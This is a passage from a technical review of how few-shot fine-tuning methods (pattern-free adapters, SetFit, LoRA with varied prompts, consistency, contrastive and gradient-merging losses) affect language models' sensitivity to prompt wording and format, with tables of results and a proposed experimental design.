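The design of the trained layers may matter less when the settings are well chosen. *MetaTT* (2025) compares LoRA with two more compact variants on RoBERTa, using eight seeds and each method's best settings, and reports similar variation for all three.

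### The mask, the label words and a small test set

Even without a pattern, the mask has to go somewhere in the input. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried four arrangements, whose accuracies differ much more on some datasets than they do on average. The table gives validation accuracy, where a and b are the two texts and a vertical bar means the model receives them as separate segments.

| Arrangement | CB | RTE | QNLI | MRPC | QQP | WiC |
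|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a ___ b` | 91.6 | 69.1 | 83.3 | 69.5 | 82.8 | 59.5 |
| `a b ___` | 89.8 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 79.2 | 60.3 |
| `a \| ___ b` | 88.9 | 64.5 | 77.7 | 66.4 | 72.5 | 60.2 |
| `a \| b ___` | 86.5 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 70.2 | 59.5 |

The arrangement changes accuracy by up to 11.3 points on QNLI and 12.6 on QQP, about as much as the larger gaps between hand-written patterns. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used only `a ___ b` in their pattern-free experiments on pairs, so their results do not include the variation caused by the choice of arrangement.

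The choice of mask position may also explain part of the gain over PET. Four of the five hand-written pairs for QNLI, QQP and MRPC put the mask at the end, while the adapter version puts it in the middle. On QNLI and QQP, the middle position was better by 11.3 and 3.6 points in validation, and the adapter version beat PET's average by 4.8 and 8.4 points in the test. MRPC does not fit this explanation, because the middle position was 2.1 points worse there and the adapter version still gained 3.9 points.

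The size of the position effect on new data is uncertain because the validation scores are too high. With the mask in the middle, PERFECT averaged 83.3% on the QNLI validation sets but only 74.1% on the test set. The researchers also used these small validation sets to choose which model checkpoint to keep.

The pattern-free test also uses one hand-picked set of label words per dataset, while PET's figures include every set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the first set and described the choice as random, because there was no pattern for the label words to match. For QNLI, QQP and MRPC, two of PET's five pairs of patterns and label words use "true" and "false" instead of "yes" and "no", so some of PET's spread on these datasets may come from the label words, which the adapter version held fixed.

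CB contributes more to the averages than its size justifies. Its test set has only 56 items, so each is worth 1.8 points. PET's worst run got 41 right and the worst adapter run got 50, so the 16.1-point gain on CB comes from nine items. The overall result does not depend on CB, since without it the average worst-case gain over all PET pairs would be 8.6 points instead of 9.2.

### PERFECT in other hands

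Tunstall and colleagues ran PERFECT on datasets they chose, adapting the settings in its published code. They compared it with their own method, SetFit, which also needs no pattern. SetFit starts from a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. It trains the encoder on pairs of texts so that texts with the same label get similar vectors, then fits a simple classifier to those vectors. K examples give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so even a small sample provides many.

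The table gives average scores over five single-text datasets, with the average standard deviation over ten training samples in brackets.

| Method | 8 examples per class | 64 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier head, all weights | 43.0 (5.2) | 69.7 (7.8) |
| PERFECT | 48.7 (6.0) | 72.7 (1.9) |
| ADAPET, one written pattern | 58.3 (3.6) | 73.8 (2.2) |
| SetFit | 62.3 (4.9) | 75.3 (1.3) |

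With eight examples per class, PERFECT was less accurate and less stable than ADAPET. On CR, it averaged 81.5% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, compared with 91.0% and 1.3 for ADAPET. On a spam dataset, it scored 79.3%, below the classifier head's 85.0%. With 64 examples, PERFECT was slightly more stable than ADAPET.

These results are consistent with the original ones. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported 90.0% on CR and 42.7% on SST-5 with 16 examples per class. Both figures fall between the scores that Tunstall and colleagues measured with eight and 64 examples. Adapters may need more than eight examples per class to learn the information about the task that a pattern provides from the start.

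However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pattern. ADAPET used a large ALBERT model, which Tunstall and colleagues chose because it did best among several. ADAPET's training loss also differs from PERFECT's. Tunstall and colleagues used a single pattern for all English datasets, the text followed by `this is ___`, with the names of the labels as label words. The good results show that a generic pattern can work well without being tuned for the task, but testing only one pattern does not measure how sensitive ADAPET is to the choice. All the datasets consist of single texts, so the re-run also does not test text pairs, where Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found their largest gains.

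*Few-shot learning for sentence pair classification and its applications in software engineering* (2023) largely reproduced the scores for SetFit and the classifier head, though the scores on one dataset differed slightly at 64 examples per class. This makes the SetFit paper's general procedure more credible, but the replication covers only those two methods, not PERFECT.

### The missing experiment

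The published results leave a gap that a fairly simple experiment could fill. It would cross two choices, whether the input has a written pattern and whether training adjusts all the weights or only adapters:

| | All weights | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Written patterns | A | B |
| Null pattern | C | D |

The pattern-free test compares a model that has the pattern but no adapters (A) with one that has adapters but no pattern (D), so it can't separate the effect of adding adapters from the effect of removing the pattern. If B is the model with both and C is the model with neither, the difference (D − C) − (B − A) measures how much more adapters help when the pattern is missing. If it is zero, adapters help equally with and without the pattern and do not specifically replace it.

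Logan and colleagues came closest to this design by crossing a written pattern and a null pattern with full and bias-only tuning. The corresponding difference in their average scores, with biases in place of adapters, is 2.1 points for RoBERTa and −4.6 for ALBERT. Training only the biases made up for the missing pattern in one model and increased the loss from omitting it in the other. They used only one written pattern per task, so they could not measure sensitivity to the choice of written pattern.

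A full experiment needs several patterns in every cell. With five written patterns, five training samples and four seeds, each cell in the top row has 100 runs. On pair tasks, the null pattern should also have five arrangements of the texts and the mask, since a single arrangement would make it look stable only because nothing varied. On single-text tasks, the text and the mask have only two possible orders, so the experimenter would need to add seeds or compare equal-sized subsets of the runs. All four cells should use the same label words, samples and seeds, and some written patterns should place the mask where a null pattern does.

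Pecher and colleagues recommend using at least as many combinations of the other factors as settings of the factor under study, and found their estimates stable with 20 combinations and ten settings. Five patterns and 20 combinations of sample and seed meet this recommendation, but ten patterns would be safer. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) argues that a difference between two training procedures is informative only if the comparison controls for how the models are selected and how much runs vary. The columns would need different learning rates, but each method should get the same number of tuning attempts.

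The 400 runs would take a moderate amount of compute. At the speeds that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured on QNLI, 6,000 steps would take about 25 minutes when training adapters and 36 when training all weights. All the runs together would need about 200 hours on one graphics card, plus evaluation time.

Several of these outcomes could occur together:

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
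| Written patterns differ as much in B as in A | Adapters do not reduce sensitivity to the pattern. |
| Written patterns differ less in B than in A | Adapters reduce the sensitivity itself, so a person could keep a pattern and worry less about its wording. |
| Accuracy falls from A to C, but not from B to D | Adapters take over work that the pattern was doing, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues claim. |
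| Accuracy is the same in A and C | The added words were not needed with full tuning, so adapters had nothing to replace. |
| Scores vary less between samples and seeds in both B and D | Adapters stabilise training in general, with or without a pattern. |
| Accuracy is higher in B than in D | The pattern still provides information that adapters do not learn from a few dozen examples. |

A third column for bias-only tuning would show whether any benefit is specific to adapters. If bias-only tuning gave the same results, the benefit would come from keeping most of the model frozen, and this method, which trains fewer parameters, would be enough.

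## Making larger fine-tuned models less dependent on wording

Studies of generative models with one to nine billion parameters usually focus on sensitivity to how prompts are worded at test time. Most use thousands of training examples, and one uses more than 400,000, so they provide only indirect evidence about few-shot fine-tuning.

Many of them use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which correct the model's existing weight matrices instead of inserting extra layers as PERFECT does. If W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, the model uses

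W + (α/r) B A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. With r = 8, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers needs 65,536 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

### Fine-tuning with one fixed instruction

Choi tested whether ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to wording when every training example has the same instruction. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 10,000 query-passage pairs, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters that already had general instruction training.

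At test time, each model re-ranked 100 candidate passages per query by how much more likely it made the answer "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, measures how well the model chose and ordered the top ten passages, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Choi repeated the test with ten paraphrased instructions, none identical to a training instruction. The table shows the sensitivity, the standard deviation of the ten scores in points, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

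| Model | Before training | Trained with a short instruction | Trained with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

At the two smaller Qwen3 sizes, training with either instruction reduced sensitivity by 54 to 71%. Much of this came from improved scores on the instructions that had performed poorly before training. The 1.7B model scored between 20.0 and 47.5 before training, depending on the paraphrase, and between 48.0 and 55.5 after training with the short instruction.

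The 8B model was already fairly insensitive to wording. Its spread fell by 31% with the short training instruction and rose by 50% with the detailed one, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two trained versions was more reliable. It was 1.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.73) and had the same direction for all three seeds. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short one, gave almost the same difference. The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the test queries, and three seeds give little information about variation between training runs.

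The detailed instruction defined relevance strictly and required the model to reject passages that merely touch on the topic. After training with it, the 8B model improved on eight of the ten paraphrases but got worse on two, including the bare question `Does the passage answer the query?`. After training with the short instruction, it improved on all ten. The short instruction includes the phrase "the passage answers the query", which appears almost unchanged in the two paraphrases Choi prints, so its advantage may come partly from resembling the test. The training instructions differ in both length and strictness, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

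This result did not hold for every model of similar size. Gemma's difference was in the same direction as the 8B Qwen3 model's, but its confidence interval included zero. Mistral's difference was tiny and in the opposite direction.

In Choi's second experiment, on the relevance of products to shopping queries, the effect of training on the spread depended on how Choi obtained the answers. When the 8B Qwen3 model wrote its answer freely, the spread over ten instructions rose from 1.21 points before training to 1.41 and 1.71 after training with two different instructions. When Choi instead took the label to which the model gave the higher probability, the spread went from 1.36 to 1.19 and 1.38. Average accuracy was similar under both procedures, and over 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels, so formatting errors can't explain the discrepancy. Hua and colleagues had also found that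 the scoring method can make a model appear sensitive to wording.

These changes are at most half a point, and the ten test instructions included the ones used in training. One model wrote correct answers for 70.3% of products with the instruction it was trained on and an average of 66.8% with the other nine. Excluding that instruction from the published averages removes this model's increase in spread, but not the other model's.

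### Why a reworded prompt can change the answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined what happens inside a model when two prompts have the same meaning. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that a layer computes for the two prompts, p₀ and p₁ the resulting probabilities of the correct next token, and g the gradient of log p₀ with respect to h₀. If the vectors are close, then approximately

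|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The answer can therefore change a lot only if the model is sensitive at that point or the two vectors are far apart. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the vectors grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, whereas image classifiers tend to bring inputs of the same class together. The growing distance alone is not conclusive, because the vectors also tend to get longer from layer to layer, and a large upper bound does not mean the answer changes much. Liu and Chu found better evidence by forcing the two vectors to coincide at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity.

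Fine-tuning seems to stabilise only part of how a model responds to a prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each output score down into the effects of combinations of words, such as "green hand" meaning a beginner. Across 50 open models, those with instruction or chat training were less sensitive than base models, mainly because the effects of small combinations changed less when the template changed. The effects of large combinations, which are the least stable, did not stabilise in the same way.

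### Training on many wordings

The simplest remedy is to vary the prompt during training. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, do this as follows:

1. Ask ten commercial language models to write prompts for the task, some after seeing human-written examples and some without any.
2. Divide the prompts at random into a training set and a test set, in a ratio of eight to one.
3. Pick a training prompt at random and use it for K consecutive training steps, then pick another. The labelled examples stay the same throughout.

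The PAFT experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuned with LoRA on commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. The table gives averages over five test sets. The spread is the standard deviation over prompts that PAFT had not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 8.4 |
| LoRA, one human-written prompt | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| LoRA, prompt with the best training accuracy | 80.3 | 3.6 |
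| LoRA, one prompt found by automatic search (ZOPO) | 83.3 | 3.6 |
| LoRA, varied prompts (PAFT) | 87.6 | 1.6 |

Training with one human-written prompt nearly halved the spread, and varying the prompts cut the remaining spread by two thirds. All the trained models used LoRA, so LoRA can't explain the second reduction. Searching for a better single prompt helped much less.

The test prompts were new to the PAFT model, but they came from the same ten language models as its training prompts. Users' own prompts may differ more from the training prompts. Wei and colleagues also report how many test prompts exceed a chosen accuracy, but these figures are not fully reliable. On one test set, they report that the model trained with a human-written prompt averages 92.35% across the prompts but exceeds 90% on none of them, which is impossible.

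*Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) also reports that models trained with a single template remained sensitive to changes in the template. It used LoRA to train FLAN models, which are T5 models with instruction training, to label the columns of data tables.

### Penalising disagreement between wordings

Varied prompts teach the model the right answer to each wording separately. A consistency loss adds an explicit penalty when two wordings lead to different predictions. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) describes one version:

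1. Feed the model an original text and an altered version with the same correct answer.
2. Compute the usual cross-entropy for both.
3. Measure how far apart the two output distributions are, and add this distance to the loss.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with the average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where the sums run over all possible tokens. If one wording gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.06. The model would answer "Yes" both times, but the loss still pushes the probabilities together. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero even if both favour the wrong answer, so the cross-entropy remains necessary. Paraphrases can differ in length, which makes it hard to compare outputs token by token, and in that case the method compares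 distributions averaged over the whole output.

Consistency training can also work without labels. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) proposes taking the answer a model confidently gives for most wordings and using it as the training target for the others. The risk is that the majority answer may be wrong.

A contrastive loss acts earlier, on the model's internal vectors. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) trains a model to give similar vectors to the same task input under different instructions. Let h be the vector for one prompt, h⁺ the vector for a reworded version, and h⁻ the vectors for prompts with different inputs. With sim for cosine similarity and τ for a temperature, the loss is

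−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

Suppose τ is 0.05 and there is one prompt with a different input. If the reworded prompt has a similarity of 0.9 and the other prompt 0.8, the loss is 0.13. If both have a similarity of 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. Some of the prompts with different inputs use the same instruction as the original, so the model can't reduce the loss just by matching shared words. This remedy addresses the growing distance that Liu and Chu describe.

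### Merging the gradients of different wordings

Sadrieh, whose 2026 master's thesis compares these remedies, looked instead at how different wordings change the model during training. If a batch contains the same examples in several wordings, each wording produces its own gradient, the list of changes it would make to the weights. Standard training averages these gradients, so opposing changes partly cancel.

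In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the trained parameters. Averaging the gradients across wordings gave a result about a fifth smaller than their typical size. The 57% overstates the conflict because it includes parameters where the opposing gradients are minute. With five wordings, roughly the average number in the training data, random signs would conflict on 94% of the parameters, so the wordings agreed much more often than chance would predict. Their gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54.

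Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, adapts a technique for merging separately trained models:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each wording.
2. In each gradient, set the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries and keep the sign of the total.
4. Average only the entries with that sign, and use the result to update the weights.

If three wordings give a parameter the gradients 4, 2 and −3, the ordinary average is 1. Prompt-TIES ignores the −3 and uses 3, the average of the other two. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops a random 20% of the entries in the second step and scales up the rest. Both methods need to hold several gradients in memory at once, although Sadrieh spreads the memory load across graphics cards.

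### How the remedies compare on unseen tasks

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets with 417,238 examples and tested them on 11 datasets of other kinds, so both the tasks and the prompts were new to the models. The training updated all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, and used LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The score measured the overlap between the model's answer and the reference.

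Sadrieh first asked whether some wordings are better than others overall. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with wording A and 80 with wording B. If 20 questions are answered correctly only with A and ten only with B, the average gap between the better and worse wording for each question is 0.3. The overall scores differ by only 0.1, so two thirds of the variation comes from the interaction between wording and question. This share averaged 54% across the test datasets and models, and it exceeded 70% on WiC and on ANLI, an entailment dataset.

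The exact share depends on how many wordings the test includes, since adding one can widen the gap for a question but never narrow it. ANLI had 15 wordings, while HellaSwag, where the share was only 15%, had five. But CB also had 15 wordings and showed a much smaller interaction than ANLI, so the number of wordings does not fully explain the differences between datasets. Where the interaction is large, choosing the single best prompt cannot remove most of the sensitivity.

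The main measure of robustness was the variance of a question's scores across wordings, averaged over questions the model answered correctly with at least one wording. Gradient merging roughly halved this variance on the two fully fine-tuned models, to about 0.06, which is the variance for a question answered correctly with 14 of 15 wordings. Merging also gave the highest accuracy on Qwen3 0.6B, but it reduced accuracy somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B.

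The measure could unfairly favour merging because a question drops out of the average if training makes the model get it wrong under every wording. Sadrieh examined six highly variable questions and found that the Llama model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but one of those answers was wrong. Qwen3 0.6B's high accuracy makes it unlikely that such cases explain all of its improvement. Merging did little to narrow the gap between the best and worst prompt overall.

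On the two LoRA models, merging lost its advantage, and methods with an extra loss did better. The gradients still conflicted, with opposite signs on 63% of the trained parameters in the Llama model. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA updates lack a common coordinate system, as earlier work found when merging finished adapters. That may not explain this result, because those adapters were trained separately, while these gradients all apply to the same adapter. Model size could also be the cause, since only the 8B models used LoRA and their variance was already much lower. Sadrieh also did not tune the learning rate separately for merging.

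Mixing all the wordings at random was the most accurate way to arrange the training data on three of the four models. It scored 1.4 to 4.1 points above the average for training on a single wording. PAFT's arrangement, where each batch uses only one wording, was usually similar or lower in accuracy. Adding wordings generally improved robustness on the two small models, with diminishing returns. Training on several wordings involved more updates than training on one, although Sadrieh's initial tests found no benefit from simply training longer.

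The extra losses were less dependable. The consistency loss did best on every measure for Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on the first wording alone. It made the Llama models' predictions more consistent on new examples of the training tasks, but not on unseen tasks.

The contrastive loss made the vectors for different wordings more alike, but only at the last token of the answer, where training applied it. When Sadrieh applied it at the last token of the prompt instead, the vectors there became much more alike, but neither accuracy nor robustness improved. This is evidence against the idea that bringing the vectors together is enough. Liu and Chu did reduce sensitivity that way, but they forced the vectors to match on the same prompts they were testing, whereas training has to make them match on prompts the model has never seen.

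None of the methods eliminated sensitivity to prompt wording. Averaged across the methods, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 34% to 57% of a model's average score. The results for Qwen3 8B warrant particular caution because Sadrieh trained the output layer with LoRA in the large Llama model but not in Qwen3 8B.

### Varied formats on 52 tasks

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about training on varied prompts. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Their prompts differed in format rather than wording. For example, one prompt might use `Question:` and label the options with letters, while another might use `QUESTION-` and numbers.

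For each task, they took the difference between the best and worst accuracy over ten formats. They then compared each remedy with ordinary prompting that included two worked examples:

- Batch calibration reduced the gap significantly on six of the eight models. It averages each label's log-probability over a batch of inputs and subtracts this average from the label's score, which corrects a general preference for one label.
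- Template ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities from five formats, reduced the gap on four models but lowered accuracy.
- LoRA training with varied formats reduced the gap on one model, increased it on another and made no significant difference on six. It gave by far the highest accuracy.

Adding a consistency loss to the LoRA training widened the gaps and lowered accuracy on every model tested. Calibration assumes that the labels are fairly balanced, and when 90% of the examples had the same label, its results worsened more than those of any other method.

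The LoRA result is weaker evidence against varied training than it looks. The experiment included no LoRA model trained on a single format, so it can't show whether varying the formats works better than ordinary fine-tuning, which is the comparison in which PAFT did well. The two worked examples also used the same format as the question, which gave the models a strong starting point before fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues found that such examples considerably reduce sensitivity.

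Seleznyov and colleagues also found that models were more sensitive to format when they wrote an answer than when their most probable option was taken as the answer. For the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, the standard deviation across formats was 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with ranked options. Written answers had to match the reference exactly after normalisation, so strict scoring may explain some of this gap.

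Larger models varied less with the format. On ten of the tasks, the average gap was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Individual tasks still showed gaps of eight to ten points. Taking a majority vote over several formats lowered the averages to 1.8 and 2.8 points without any training, but every answer then requires several calls to the model.

### Whether low-rank adapters reduce sensitivity by themselves

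None of these studies shows that a low-rank adapter reduces sensitivity by itself. Choi found large reductions after training with LoRA on a single instruction, so varied data can't explain them. But learning the task may have caused them, and full fine-tuning might have produced the same reductions. Wei and colleagues also have no fully fine-tuned model for comparison, and their largest reduction in spread, relative to training on one prompt, came from varying the prompts. Sadrieh used both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, but on models of different sizes.

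*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving the adapter itself a role in reducing sensitivity to wording. It limits the size of the LoRA correction, on the theory that a large correction can amplify the effect of small changes in the prompt. It also uses a consistency loss that compares parts of a summary instead of the whole text. The method made summaries more robust to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, but this result is for the whole method, not the size limit alone. Ordinary LoRA training also doesn't include such a limit.

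A fair test would resemble the one proposed for adapters and written patterns, with LoRA in place of the adapters and reworded prompts at test time. It would also require careful tuning of the learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that choosing a better rate for LoRA reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 1.99 to 0.65 points. LoRA and full fine-tuning then reached practically the same accuracy, 84.5% and 84.1%. Those figures concern random seeds rather than wording, but they show that the effects of a poorly chosen learning rate could easily be mistaken for a property of LoRA itself.
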